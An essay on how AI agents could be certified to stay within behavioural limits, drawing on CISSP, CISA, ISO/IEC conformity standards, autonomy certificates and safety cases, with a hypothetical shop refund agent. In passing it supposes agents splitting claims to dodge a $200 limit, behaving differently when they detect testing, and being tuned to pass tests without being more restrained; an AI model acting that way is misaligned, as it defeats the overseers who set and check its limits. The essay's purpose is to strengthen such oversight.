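# Certifying the behaviour of AI agents, and what professional security credentials can teach it

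## What it would mean to certify an agent's behaviour

An independent body certifies something by examining it against written requirements and then stating that it met them. Electrical goods, a company's quality procedures and a person's professional competence can all be certified. In computer security, people sit examinations for CISSP (Certified Information Systems Security Professional) and CISA (Certified Information Systems Auditor). An employer who sees either credential on a CV knows that an independent body has examined the applicant.

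AI agents, meaning software built on AI models that acts through tools with limited human supervision, now do some of the work that employees do. A firm that uses one would like a similar, though slightly different, assurance that the agent is good enough at the job and will keep to the limits the firm has set. The developer can promise this but is also selling the agent. With a certificate of behaviour, an outside party would vouch for the promise.

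### An agent and its boundary

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as a compound software system that includes one or more AI models, operates within an environment and takes actions there. The word "compound" matters for certification because an agent's behaviour comes from all its parts together, including its models, its instructions, its tools (the software through which it acts) and the data it can read.

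Feng and colleagues also separate an agent's agency, which depends on the tools it has, from its autonomy, the extent to which its designers let it run without a user's involvement. An agent with only a calculator has little agency, but it can have a good deal of autonomy if it runs unattended all day. An agent that has many tools but asks its user before every step has a lot of agency and little autonomy. They treat autonomy as a choice developers make, not an automatic result of the agent's capability. Limits on an agent therefore have to specify both which actions it may take and when it must stop and involve a human.

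An online shop might put an agent in its customer-service chat. The agent may read order records and refund up to $200. It must pass larger claims to a human, and it must never change account details. These stated limits are its behavioural boundary.

| Status | Action |
|---|---|
| Permitted | Read order records; refund up to $200 |
| Escalated | Pass any claim above $200 to a human |
| Forbidden | Change account details |

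Even a boundary this short leaves some cases undecided. If a customer returns two items from one order, each worth $150, it is unclear whether that is two refunds within the limit or one $300 claim that should have gone to a human. It is also unclear whether a delivery address is an account detail. A human clerk would ask a supervisor, but an auditor needs the answers in advance. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) is the standard that defines the field's vocabulary, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It notes that the requirements come before the audit, so that the auditor knows what information to collect. I expect a fair part of the work of certifying an agent to be getting its owner to finish writing the boundary.

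### What a certificate amounts to

ISO/IEC 17000 uses the general term attestation for issuing a statement, after a decision, that someone has shown that stated requirements are met. The specific name depends on who issues the statement. A developer that vouches for its own agent makes a declaration. A body that is independent of the developer and has no interest in the agent as a user issues a certification. If the shop tests the agent before buying, it is independent of the developer but has a user's interest, and ISO/IEC has no special name for any statement it might then make.

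A certificate is a statement by a body other than the developer that a named thing met stated requirements at a stated time. It carries no legal guarantee of its own, as ISO/IEC notes. If the certified refund agent pays $5,000 to a fraudster, the shop's chances of recovering the money depend on its contracts and the law.

"At a stated time" is the difficult part. ISO/IEC 17000 distinguishes two ways of confirming a claim. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or results already obtained is true, while validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Suppose an auditor sends the refund agent 500 trial refund claims and it escalates every one above $200. Verification can confirm that result. But the shop is buying the agent for next month's customers, so it wants validation, and no number of past trials can provide that without some argument that next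 month will resemble the trials.

### A person, a product or a management system

Certification bodies follow different international standards depending on what they certify. The analogy with CISSP and CISA points first to the standard for certifying people, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), also known as ISO/IEC 17024 and now in its third edition. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), a guide from the former International Accreditation Forum, describes personnel certification as confirming that an individual has the required experience, knowledge, skills or other attributes. Confidence in such certification depends partly on periodic reassessment.

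An agent does work like an employee's but differs from an employee in most other ways that matter for certification. A certified person is one individual who carries a competence from job to job and usually changes slowly. The shop can run four hundred copies of its refund agent at once, and the supplier can replace the underlying model overnight without changing the name in the chat window. The 2026 edition still covers only human candidates, and its new requirements on artificial intelligence apply to certification bodies that use AI in their own process.

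ISO/IEC 17065, *Conformity assessment* (2012), covers products. The agent qualifies on paper, since the definition of a product includes services and software, with a computer program as one of the examples. Some product schemes consist only of type testing, in which a laboratory examines a specimen and nobody checks later units. This is reasonable when each unit behaves like the specimen. It is less suited to the refund agent, because the agent's next action depends on what a customer writes, and a language model can respond differently to the same message on two occasions.

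It is also hard to say whose product the agent is. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the client is the party responsible to the certification body for ensuring that the requirements are met. The shop wrote the refund agent's instructions and set the $200 limit, but one company may have trained the model and another built the agent around it, so that none of the three controls the whole agent.

A certificate can also cover how an organisation runs itself. The standard for bodies that issue such certificates is ISO/IEC 17021-1, *Conformity assessment* (2015). According to *ISO/IEC 17021-1 Conformity Assessment*, from the American accreditation body ANAB, this kind of certification gives assurance that an organisation has implemented a system for managing the relevant aspects of its activities. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out such a system for organisations that develop or use AI. At the shop, an auditor might look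 at who approves changes to the agent's instructions, how often staff read its logs and what they do after an error. These findings are useful, but they don't rule out that the agent refunded $900 this morning.

Product certification is the nearest fit, then, but it needs to be combined with elements of the other two. The ISO/IEC vocabulary allows the object of an assessment to be any combination of products, persons, organisations and several other things. Some product schemes already combine tests of the product with an assessment of the supplier's quality system and later checks on samples from the market. A workable certificate for the refund agent would probably combine tests of the agent itself with an examination of how the shop controls changes to it, and set a date for repeating both.

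### Accreditation, licences and digital certificates

Accreditation attests that a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. An accredited body might therefore certify the refund agent, but the agent itself is not accredited.

A certificate is only a finding and, unlike a licence, is not required for an agent to work, so an uncertified agent may operate wherever someone will accept it. A rule-maker can make permission depend on certification, though. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models agents that shop or book inside a user's account on someone else's platform. Under its Certified Delegation regime, the platform could not turn away a certified agent merely because it is automated, but could still refuse an uncertified one. Among other conditions, a certified agent would need explicit authorisation that the user could revoke, and it would have to be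 auditable and respect the platform's traffic limits. Such a rule makes the certificate work much like a licence. It also makes the certifier's mistakes more serious, because an agent wrongly passed gains protected access to the platform and one wrongly failed can lose its market.

Despite their name, digital certificates have the least to do with behaviour, because they are cryptographic credentials that prove identity. Biometric Update's *Entrust launches AI agent trust program as ITU develops identity frameworks* reports that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has formed a focus group that treats which agent is acting as a separate question from whether that agent can be expected to stay within approved limits. A digital certificate could prove to the shop's payment system that an order for a $2,000 refund came from the shop's own agent, but not that the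 refund was within the agent's approved limits.

### Who does what

Suppose a retailers' association draws up a scheme for customer-service agents. As the scheme owner, it writes and updates the requirements and the rules for awarding a certificate. One requirement might be that an agent must escalate every claim above its limit. A certification body operates the scheme and decides whether the refund agent gets its certificate. The auditor gathers and judges the evidence, which could mean sending trial claims, reading logs and talking to the staff who receive the escalated cases. An accreditation body checks the certification body.

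These need not be four separate organisations. ISO/IEC accepts that a certification body may own the scheme it operates, and the auditor may be on its staff. But under ISO/IEC 17065 a certification body may not design, make, distribute or maintain the product it certifies, or offer consultancy to its clients. Whoever reviews the evidence and whoever makes the decision must have taken no part in the evaluation, according to the clauses reproduced in the United States Department of Agriculture's checklist for its own ISO 17065 programme (USDA, 2019). Staff who have given consultancy on a product must also stay out of the review and the decision for a set period, often two years, so someone who helped the shop tune its agent's instructions in spring could not approve the agent that autumn.

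An accreditation body's authority can come from a government, from contracts, from the scheme owner or simply from acceptance in the market. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, describes its members as officially recognised by their governments, with one body for each EU member state. But accreditation is voluntary in most countries, according to IAF, though many certification bodies seek it. A certificate for an AI agent may therefore come from a firm that no accreditation body has examined.

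### When the agent changes

Every certificate has a scope, and under ISO/IEC 17065 the scope identifies the product, the scheme and the standards applied, with their publication dates. A model number is enough to identify a kettle, but an agent needs a fuller description. Feng and colleagues specify the example agent in their paper by its model, tools and environment, and a refund agent's scope would also need to list its instructions and data. It would read roughly as follows: this version of the model, with these instructions, a tool for reading order records and a tool for issuing refunds, connected to the shop's order database and answering the shop's customers in English.

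Suppose the auditor finds in March that the agent kept to its boundary in every trial. In April the shop switches to a new version of the model from its supplier. The old version passed a $240 claim to a human, but the new one refunds $200 itself and passes on only the remaining $40. The shop may prefer this, but the auditor never saw it. In May a manager adds an instruction to settle complaints in the first conversation wherever possible, which is sensible but conflicts directly with escalating them to a human. In June the shop adds a tool for correcting delivery addresses so that the agent can resend lost parcels. The auditor was right in March that the agent never changed account details, but it had no means of changing them then, so the trials gave no evidence about what it would do once it could.

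In product certification, the client must tell the certification body without delay about changes that may affect conformity. ISO/IEC gives modifications to the product as one example. The certification body then decides on a response, such as a new evaluation and decision, or a certificate with a different scope. If it finds that the product no longer meets the requirements, it can increase surveillance, narrow the scope, or suspend or withdraw the certificate. Under the USDA checklist, new information can also count as a change even when the product has stayed the same, which matters a good deal for agents. If customers start sharing wording that gets $400 refunds out of the agent, the March finding is out of date even though the software has not changed.

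I see two problems with applying this procedure to agents. The first is that a shop that rents its model through another company may not hear of every revision, so it cannot report them all. The second, which is harder, is deciding which changes matter. An engineer can be fairly confident that new lettering on a kettle leaves its wiring alone, but one sentence added to an agent's instructions may alter its behaviour more than a new database would. Reassessing the agent after every edit would make certification too expensive for most shops, but without any reassessment the certificate would soon describe an agent that the shop no longer runs. ISO/IEC 17065 does not specify which changes should lead to a full reassessment. It leaves surveillance largely to each scheme, but requires periodic checks of any client that continues to display a certification mark.

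Anyone offered a certificate for an agent needs to know what it covers, what evidence supports it, who awarded it and how long it lasts. The refund agent's certificate might cover a specific model version with specific instructions and two tools, based on evidence from 500 trial claims and three months of logs. An accredited body that did not help build the agent might award it for twelve months, or until the shop changes any of the parts named in the scope.

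## CISSP and CISA: how the human credentials work and what carries over to agents

A certificate for the refund agent would have to specify what it covers, what evidence supports it, who awards it and how long it lasts, as CISSP and CISA do for people. ISC2, a nonprofit membership organisation for cybersecurity professionals, awards CISSP to people who design and manage an organisation's security. ISACA, a professional association, awards CISA to people who audit information systems, checking how well an organisation protects and controls them. More than 200,000 people have earned CISA since 1978, according to ISACA's *What is covered on the CISA exam?*.

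CISSP and CISA both require a candidate to pass an exam, have several years of relevant work experience, get someone to confirm that experience, and commit to a code of ethics. Most of the difficulty in applying this model to agents lies in the requirements other than the exam.

### From the job to the exam

Each exam is based on a study of the job. Every three years, ISC2 runs a job task analysis, in which members check the CISSP exam's content against the work that security staff currently do. The most recent change to the exam took effect in April 2024, according to ISC2's *Changes to CISSP Exam Weighting* (2023). The exam covers eight subject areas, or domains, and the analysis determines how much each one counts. ISC2's *CISSP Certification Exam Outline* gives security and risk management the most weight, at 16%, and asset security 10%.

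ISACA's equivalent study has produced five domains and 43 tasks for CISA, such as evaluating how an organisation manages its logs or controls changes to its software. Under ISACA's guide, exam question writers must tie every new question to a topic and a task, and pitch it at the "minimally competent" candidate, someone with three to five years' experience who would only just pass. An employer can therefore infer from a CISA that the holder met this minimum standard, but not how far they exceeded it.

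CISSP uses adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses questions as the candidate goes along. The computer estimates ability from the difficulty of the questions the candidate has completed, according to *ISC2 Certified Information Systems Security Professional*, an overview from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Two candidates can get different questions, and a different number of them, but the pass mark is the same.

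The table below lists the main requirements. The time limit, pass mark and experience waiver for CISA come from Training Camp's *What Is CISA?* and Pocket Prep's *What to Study for the ISACA CISA Exam*, both published by exam-preparation companies. The other figures come from the issuers.

| | CISSP | CISA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 to 150 | 150 |
| Time | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| Pass mark | 700 out of 1,000 | 450 on a scale from 200 to 800 |
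| Experience | 5 years, in at least two of the eight domains | 5 years in auditing, control or security, within the past ten |
| Largest waiver | 1 year | 3 years |
| Continuing education | 120 credits in three years | 120 hours in three years, with at least 20 each year |
| Yearly fee | $135 | $45 for ISACA members, $85 for others |

### Who vouches for the candidate

After passing the exam, a CISSP candidate has nine months to apply for the credential. Another ISC2-certified professional in good standing must endorse the application, confirming that the candidate's account of their experience is true as far as the endorser knows. Candidates who don't know anyone suitable can ask ISC2 to endorse them, but then have to prove their employment. ISC2 also audits some applications at random, according to its *Apply for Certification*. For CISA, ISACA asks for confirmation from a supervisor or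 manager instead, and gives candidates five years from the exam to apply, according to its *How to get CISA certified*.

These checks establish that someone did the work, but they are weaker evidence of how well the work was done, since an endorser may know the candidate only slightly and a manager may vouch for the candidate as a favour.

Someone who passes the CISSP exam without the required experience can become an Associate of ISC2 and has six years to gain that experience. ISC2 thus has a separate title for people who have demonstrated only knowledge.

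### Keeping the credential and losing it

Holders of either credential agree to a code of ethics. ISC2's four general rules require members to protect society, act honestly and lawfully, serve employers and clients competently, and work for the good of the profession. Members must report breaches they see other members commit, and failing to do so can itself be a breach. A peer review panel handles members who break the code knowingly or intentionally, and may revoke their certification. ISC2's ethics committee advises on complaints and on candidates whose backgrounds need approval before they can sit an exam.

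ISACA's code is more specific about audit work. Holders must take on only work they can reasonably expect to complete competently, and must disclose significant facts that would distort their results if left out. Anyone who witnesses a breach can report it, anonymously if they prefer, and the accused can respond and appeal, according to ISACA's *Code of Professional Ethics*. Under one of the conduct policies in ISACA's *Our People are Our Strength*, a complaint can lead to loss of certification.

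Neither issuer requires holders to retake the exam at renewal. CISSP holders must earn 120 credits over three years, usually at one credit per hour of learning. ISC2's *Certification Maintenance Handbook* lists reading a white paper and attending a security conference as ways to earn them. Up to 30 credits can come from general professional development, such as a course in emotional intelligence, but ordinary work earns none. Members can't earn credits by retaking an exam they have passed. ISC2 renews the certification automatically if a member has the credits and has paid the fees, so someone could hold a CISSP for fifteen years after passing one three-hour exam.

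CISA works in much the same way, with a yearly minimum as well as a three-year total of 120 hours (ISACA, *How do I maintain my CISA?*). From January 2027, ISACA will let holders spend up to 30 of those hours on skills outside the exam outline, such as leadership (ISACA, *CPE Policy Changes for 2027*).

Both organisations check a random sample of the education their holders report. A CISSP holder who falls short of the credits has 90 days to catch up before ISC2 suspends the certification, disables the holder's digital badge and removes them from its public verification tool. After two years of suspension, ISC2 terminates the certification. A former holder can regain it by passing the exam again or by earning 120 credits within a year. ISACA is stricter. Its *Continuing Professional Education (CPE) Policy* (2026) requires anyone with a revoked credential to retake the exam and reapply.

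Outside bodies also accredit the programmes. ISC2 says CISSP was the first information-security credential to meet ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for certifying people, and that ANAB accredits it. Training Camp lists CISA as accredited under the same standard. ISC2 gives compliance with the standard as one reason for its random audits of credits. An employer who doesn't know a CISSP applicant relies on ISC2 to have checked the applicant and on ANAB to have checked ISC2.

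### Do holders do better work?

Employers often use credentials like CISSP as a proxy for technical knowledge and experience, according to Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026). This is sensible, since the exam tests knowledge and the application checks experience. A job analysis gives grounds for thinking that the exam covers the right subjects, but it can't show whether holders do better work. To find that out, researchers would have to follow holders and similar people without the credential into similar jobs, and compare something like the number of security weaknesses each group missed. Neither ISC2's outline of the CISSP exam nor ISACA's description of the CISA exam reports such a comparison.

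It would be hard to do a good study of what the exam itself contributes. Holders have years of experience and somebody willing to vouch for them, so they might outperform other applicants even if the exam contributed nothing. People who choose to prepare for it may also have been more diligent to start with. And security has few clear measures of success, because a company without a break-in may have excellent staff or may just have been lucky.

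In a personal account published by ISACA, Todd Fitzgerald, a former chief information security officer with about 15 certifications, describes preparing for AAISM, a newer ISACA credential in AI security management. He booked the exam 45 days ahead, read the official guide of about 200 pages several times and worked through 200 practice questions, then passed with at least 45 minutes to spare. He argues that nobody can bluff through such an exam. His preparation suggests that it takes study, but that an experienced person can do it in six weeks. One satisfied candidate's account on the issuer's own site is weak evidence about anyone's later work.

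An employer can accept this uncertainty because it also interviews the applicant, calls former managers and watches the new hire's first few months. A shop that bought an agent based only on an exam result would have none of this other evidence.

### An exam for an agent

The exam is the easiest part of the credential to transfer to an agent, and probably the least useful. Both exams rely heavily on multiple-choice questions about subjects that textbooks and study guides cover at length, and language models do well on such tests. Fitzgerald had to learn 200 pages, whereas a model can consult the whole guide while answering every question. A leading model would very likely pass either exam today.

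Suppose the refund agent's model takes a customer-service exam, and one question describes a customer who claims $260 when the agent's limit is $200. The model correctly picks "pass the claim to a human". The following week, a real customer writes that a manager has already approved $260, that she has been waiting nine days, and that she will post about it if she has to explain herself again. The agent has a refund tool and an instruction to settle complaints quickly. The exam question was clearly about the limit, but in the conversation the agent has to notice that the limit applies, then keep to it despite the customer's pressure and the instruction to settle quickly. The correct exam answer is therefore only slight evidence of how the agent will handle the real claim.

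The same gap exists for people. A security manager can know the rule against sharing passwords and still share one. But employers have long experience of how people who know a rule tend to behave when they could lose their jobs for breaking it, and they have no such experience with a model released last month.

Scoring is also a problem, because an exam adds up points, so a candidate can make up for a wrong answer on encryption with a right one on audit planning. Averaging doesn't work for behavioural boundaries. If an agent handles 999 claims perfectly and then changes a stranger's account details, its earlier work doesn't make up for the harm to the stranger. An exam for agents would need some requirements that a single failure breaches, though it could average performance on others, such as politeness or speed.

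Adaptive testing would work especially badly for agents. It relies on the fact that people who can answer hard questions can nearly always answer easier ones on the same subject, so the computer can skip some of the easier ones. Language models can answer a difficult question and then miss one that a trainee would get right, which people rarely do. If the computer skipped easy questions because a model had done well on hard ones, it could skip the ones the model would fail.

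If a model passed the CISSP exam, it would be most like an Associate of ISC2, someone who has demonstrated the knowledge but still needs the required work experience.

### Five years of experience in three days

An agent can do a lot of work quickly. Suppose a clerk handles 50 refund conversations a day, 230 days a year, or 57,500 in five years. The shop's four hundred copies of the agent, handling 50 conversations each a day, would pass that number before the end of the third day.

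Those three days wouldn't match the clerk's five years, though, because they include no January returns after Christmas and no change of supplier, and fraudsters haven't had time to work out which stories the agent falls for. An experience requirement for agents would work better if it were based on variety rather than volume, perhaps by requiring logs from a full year or from several shops with different customers.

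The endorser's counterpart is another shop that has already used the agent. Its reference could be more detailed than one for a person, because it could attach the agent's logs. But an ISC2 endorser is a member who has accepted a duty of honesty and can lose a credential for breaking it. A shop that recommends its supplier's agent has made no such promise, and the supplier may be giving it a discount.

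### One name, many agents

ISC2 can renew a CISSP based on courses and conferences because people change slowly. They forget things and fall behind, but a few dozen hours of learning a year can plausibly make up for that.

The three-year cycle of the human credentials suits agents badly. If a supplier replaces an agent's model, continuing education wouldn't make up for the change. If nobody changes any of its parts, an agent can stay exactly the same for a year, without getting tired or rusty as a person would. The obvious response to a significant change is to repeat the exam, which ISC2 doesn't ask of members in good standing.

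The requirements for agents may also need to change faster than those for people. ISC2's three-year cycle suits a profession whose tasks shift slowly, yet ISC2 added AI questions to all nine of its certifications in 2025 without waiting for a new credential. In April, SiliconANGLE's *ISC2 brings AI security into the heart of cybersecurity certifications* (2026) reported that ISC2 had published guidance showing where AI appears in its exam outlines. A scheme for refund agents would also have to keep up with new kinds of fraud.

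A separate difficulty is that copies of an agent share the same faults. If one clerk misunderstands the refund limit, the shop loses money only on that clerk's customers until a colleague notices, but if the agent misunderstands it, all four hundred copies make the same mistake in the same circumstances. At the volumes above, a fault that shows up in one conversation in a thousand would occur about 20 times a day. The shop can get a second opinion by hiring another clerk, but another copy of the agent will mostly repeat the first one's answer.

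### Who loses something when the agent breaks the rules

Revocation matters to CISSP holders because they may lose a job that required the credential, and colleagues may find out why it was revoked. The threat probably keeps some people honest even if they never face a disciplinary panel.

The refund agent has no salary or career to lose. Its developer can write a code of ethics into its instructions, but that only adds text that may conflict with other instructions, such as the one to settle complaints quickly. ISC2 describes its rules as high-level guidance that can't replace a professional's ethical judgement, and an auditor could hardly test an agent against guidance that general. A rule such as "Never refund more than $200" covers much less but is much easier to check. Developers can also usefully train a model to avoid an error it has made, but this fixes the product without deterring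 anyone.

Sanctions must therefore fall on a company. A certification body could withdraw the certificate, require the company to tell its customers, or temporarily refuse new applications from it. It would also need to stop the company from renaming the agent and reapplying. Three companies are behind the refund agent, and each will have good reason to blame the other two unless the scheme's rules specify in advance which company is responsible for which failure.

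The human rules also need rewording for agents. ISC2's panel acts against members who broke the code intentionally or knowingly, and there is no agreed way to establish whether an agent did anything knowingly. A scheme for agents could avoid this problem by requiring proof only that the breach happened, and applying the test of knowledge to the company, based on whether and when it knew about the fault.

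Complaints would work less well for agents than they do for people. A customer whose valid claim the agent rejects will complain, but one who receives $400 instead of $200 has good reason to keep quiet. The shop would have to check its logs to find overpayments.

Withdrawal can also be too disruptive. When ISC2 suspends one person, an employer has to cover for one member of staff. If a certification body withdraws the certificate of an agent that thousands of shops use, they may all have to shut down their customer chat on the same day. The body will therefore be tempted to wait for more evidence. It could act earlier and with less disruption by first narrowing the certificate, for instance to exclude refunds.

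### Where agents are easier to examine

Agents are easier than people to test repeatedly. An auditor can restore the refund agent's test system to its starting state after each trial, so the agent has no memory of the last attempt. The auditor can then submit the same claim a thousand times and measure how often the agent fails. An examiner can't do this with a person, who would remember the question and get bored, so a human exam gets a single answer instead of a failure rate. Rare failures still take a very large number of trials to find.

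The auditor can also change one thing at a time. If the agent escalates a $201 claim from a polite customer but pays the same claim from an angry one, the difference must come from the anger or from chance, and the auditor can run more trials to find out which. With human clerks, an examiner would have to compare different people on different days.

An auditor can also test an agent on the job itself. ISC2 and ISACA ask questions about security work partly because they can't give every candidate a real company to protect for a month. But a copy of the shop's order system can be set up at little cost, and the agent can issue any number of refunds in it without moving money. The auditor can see every call the agent makes to its tools, so they don't have to rely on the agent's own account of what it did. If the logs and test system survive, a second auditor can repeat the work, which isn't possible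 when the evidence is a manager's recollection of a candidate's five years.

These advantages apply only to situations included in the test. They also depend on the agent behaving the same way in the test as in deployment, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently.

### The case for awarding bodies

David Guérin of Brighteye, a venture-capital firm, thinks these differences call for a new kind of institution. Guérin's essay *AI agents need certifications, just like humans* proposes "awarding bodies for AI agents" that would certify an agent, rather than its underlying model, for a particular job under clearly defined conditions. Guérin has a financial interest in the idea, since the essay ends by asking founders working on the problem to get in touch, and a firm that invested in them would profit if a market for certifying agents appeared.

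Guérin notes that any company can sell an AI tax adviser or an AI teacher, often with no independent check that it can do the work, while accountants and electricians must qualify first. Guérin expects existing certification companies to struggle with agents because they are used to reviewing documents and knowledge at one point in time, while an agent needs testing at scale across many users and unusual cases. The essay predicts that certification will first test whether an agent knows the right answers, then whether it can do the job reliably, and finally whether its judgement fits the profession's standards.

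It makes sense to certify an agent in a particular job. The same model could behave well as a tutor and badly with a refund tool, so the shop would learn little from a certificate for the model. Guérin is also right that testing at scale is different work from writing exams. But ISC2 and ISACA already have processes for working out what a job involves, handling appeals and removing people who break the rules, and a start-up would have to build all of these. A partnership between an established awarding body and a firm that runs tests seems at least as likely to succeed as a start-up.

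The judgement stage is the weakest part. One of Guérin's examples is a teaching agent that must decide whether to give a struggling student the answer or make the student work it out. Experienced teachers disagree about this, and an awarding body can't mark an answer as wrong until the profession has agreed on the right one. It could still check that the agent is consistent, or that it involves a teacher in certain cases, but both checks would limit the agent's behaviour more than test its wisdom.

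Another gap in the three stages is that an agent could know its subject, do its job reliably and show decent judgement, and still exceed its authority. The refund agent might be right that a loyal customer deserves $260, but the shop set the limit because it wanted a human to make that decision. Staying within limits therefore needs its own test. Since every shop will choose different limits, a certificate for "customer-service agents" would have to show that the agent keeps to any limit the shop sets within a tested range.

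### Certifying the people instead

The other option is to leave the agent uncertified and test the people who secure or oversee it. This fits the existing credential systems much better because the candidates are human. The issuers have already started doing this.

ISACA launched AAISM, short for Advanced in AI Security Management, in 2025. According to ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management*, it is open to people who already hold CISSP or CISM, ISACA's credential for security managers. ISACA lists its three domains as AI governance and programme management, AI risk management, and AI technologies and controls. Fitzgerald reports that the exam has 90 questions. The policy for 2027 requires holders to complete 30 hours of continuing education over three years, all on the exam's subjects. O*NET OnLine's *Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM)*, an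 entry in a database of occupations, describes the credential as accredited by ANSI but still includes an invitation to join the trial version of the exam.

ISACA has two related credentials. AAIA is for auditors of AI, and candidates must hold an active CISA or a comparable audit certification (ISACA, *How to get AAIA certified*). AAIR is for people who manage AI risk across an organisation (ISACA, *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals*).

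ISC2 is further behind, and nobody can hold its AI security certification yet. It announced the certification on 15 July 2026 in *Cybersecurity professionals are invited to help establish a global standard* (2026) and asked professionals to volunteer to help define the necessary skills. Its chief executive, Scott Beale, told Axios that ISC2 would settle the scope and audience over the following five months, and ISC2 hopes to begin trial exams in early 2027. Beale expects candidates to have some security experience but not necessarily to be veterans. By August ISC2 had more than 5,000 volunteers and was still developing the certification, according to *Advancing AI Security Together* (2026).

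A holder of one of these credentials could help the shop by insisting that the refund tool itself reject anything above $200, noticing that the new address tool changes what the agent can do, and asking for new tests before the supplier's next model goes live. Unlike the agent, she is still the same person when the model changes, and she has a career to protect. If she conceals a serious fault in an audit report, a colleague has grounds under ISACA's code to report her.

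But the security manager's certificate is evidence about her, not about the agent she oversees. She may be excellent and still have a manager who overrules her, or only an hour a day to watch four hundred copies of the agent. ISACA is careful about this distinction. Its 2027 policy lets holders put the letters after their names but bars them from using the certification logo in marketing, because the logo could imply that ISACA endorses their products or services. A supplier can truthfully tell the shop that a certified security manager oversees its refund agent, but the shop would still have to ask how the agent behaved in testing.

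## Autonomy certificates: a research proposal from 2025

Certifying the security manager does not involve examining the agent. In the 2025 essay where they distinguished an agent's agency from its autonomy, Feng and colleagues also proposed that an outside body should certify the agent itself. Their "autonomy certificate" would cover only how far the agent acts without involving its user.

### Five roles for the user

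Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role the agent leaves to its user. The table's last column applies each level to the refund agent.

| Level | User's role | Controls the user must have | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Makes the plan, and starts or approves each action | Looks up an order when a clerk asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Can take over or hand back work at any point, and can see progress | Checks the order history while the clerk writes to the customer |
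| 3 | Consultant | Can give advice and preferences, and request changes | Handles the claim but asks a clerk whether this customer deserves an exception |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions, and can set which ones need it | Settles small claims alone and seeks approval above $200 |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch | Settles every claim alone |

The shop's agent is closest to level 4. Levels 3 and 4 can be hard to tell apart. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, an agent writes a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At level 3 it might ask the user what the report should achieve, while at level 4 it picks a format and asks only for confirmation. An auditor who sees the agent pause would therefore need to know how much it had already decided.

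The proposal defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in the shop's customer service chat is the customer. A customer who approves their own refund provides no oversight, so a scheme for refund agents would have to give the user's role to the shop's staff, as the table does.

The user can also be another AI agent. A level 1 agent that takes orders from a level 5 agent could run all day without a person involved, even though its certificate puts its user in charge. Certifying each agent separately wouldn't limit the autonomy of the two together.

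### The certificate as a cap

An autonomy certificate would be a digital document giving the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular technical specification (its model, instructions and tools) in a particular setting. It would be stored with the data describing the agent (its metadata), where other developers and agents could read it.

Feng and colleagues expect an autonomy certificate to help people decide what to test. A developer might concentrate on long-term planning when testing an agent certified at level 4 or 5, and on the parts that decide when to consult the user when testing one at level 2 or 3. The certificate could also help someone combining agents from several developers. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that it would be hard to steer.

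A lower autonomy level doesn't always mean a lower risk. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own with a level 4 agent that can do so only after its user clicks "approve". In practice the two pose similar risks, because clicking takes almost no effort.

The cap also covers only part of a behavioural boundary. The shop forbids its agent to change account details under any circumstances. If the agent changed a customer's details with a clerk's approval, it would stay within a level 4 certificate but break the shop's rule. The certificate covers when a human must be involved, so the shop would still need separate evidence about which actions the agent takes.

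### Applying for a certificate

To apply, a developer would give the issuer a working agent, running privately for testing, and an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent operates at a stated level and no higher. The issuer would run private tests to check that the agent meets the objectives in the case. If it does, the issuer would award a certificate for that level. Otherwise, it would ask the developer to revise the agent, the case or both.

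Feng and colleagues set no limit on resubmissions. A developer could learn a little about the private tests from each rejection and tune the agent to pass them without making it more restrained. An issuer would probably need new tests for every attempt.

The autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, which companies in industries such as nuclear power and aviation use to justify major decisions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It has four parts: objectives (what must be true), arguments (why it is true), evidence for those arguments, and scope (the conditions under which all this holds). The reader assumes the system is unsafe until persuaded otherwise. Test results alone aren't enough, because the developer must also explain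 why they justify the conclusion.

Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case for an advanced AI model. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such harm, and the evidence includes capability tests and reports from outside experts who tried to make it misbehave. The scope allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, after which the developer must write a new case.

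An autonomy case for the refund agent at level 4 might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | The agent never pays a claim above $200 without a clerk's approval |
| Argument | The refund tool rejects any payment above $200 that lacks an approval code, and only clerks can create codes |
| Evidence | The tool's source code, and logs from 500 trial claims |
| Scope | This model version, these instructions and two tools, in the shop's English-language chat |

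Setting out the argument this way exposes a flaw. The tool checks each payment, but the objective concerns each claim, so the agent could pay a $300 claim as two refunds of $150. A reviewer could easily miss this in 500 successful trials if none of the test customers returned two items. Buhl and colleagues give this kind of stress-testing as a main benefit of safety cases. They also report criticism that safety cases create false assurance, and acknowledge that little empirical evidence shows the method works, although most practitioners think it does.

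Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from established industries, where engineers begin one at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly waited until a model is finished, then argued that testers couldn't find anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the argument for its safety.

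The same objection applies to an autonomy case that a developer writes just before applying. A better one would record why the developer put the approval check in the refund tool instead of relying on an instruction to the model, and how the developer responded when early versions ignored the limit. Feng and colleagues also claim too much when they write that the case "proves" how the agent will behave. Like a safety case, it can only give reasons for confidence.

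### When the certificate lapses

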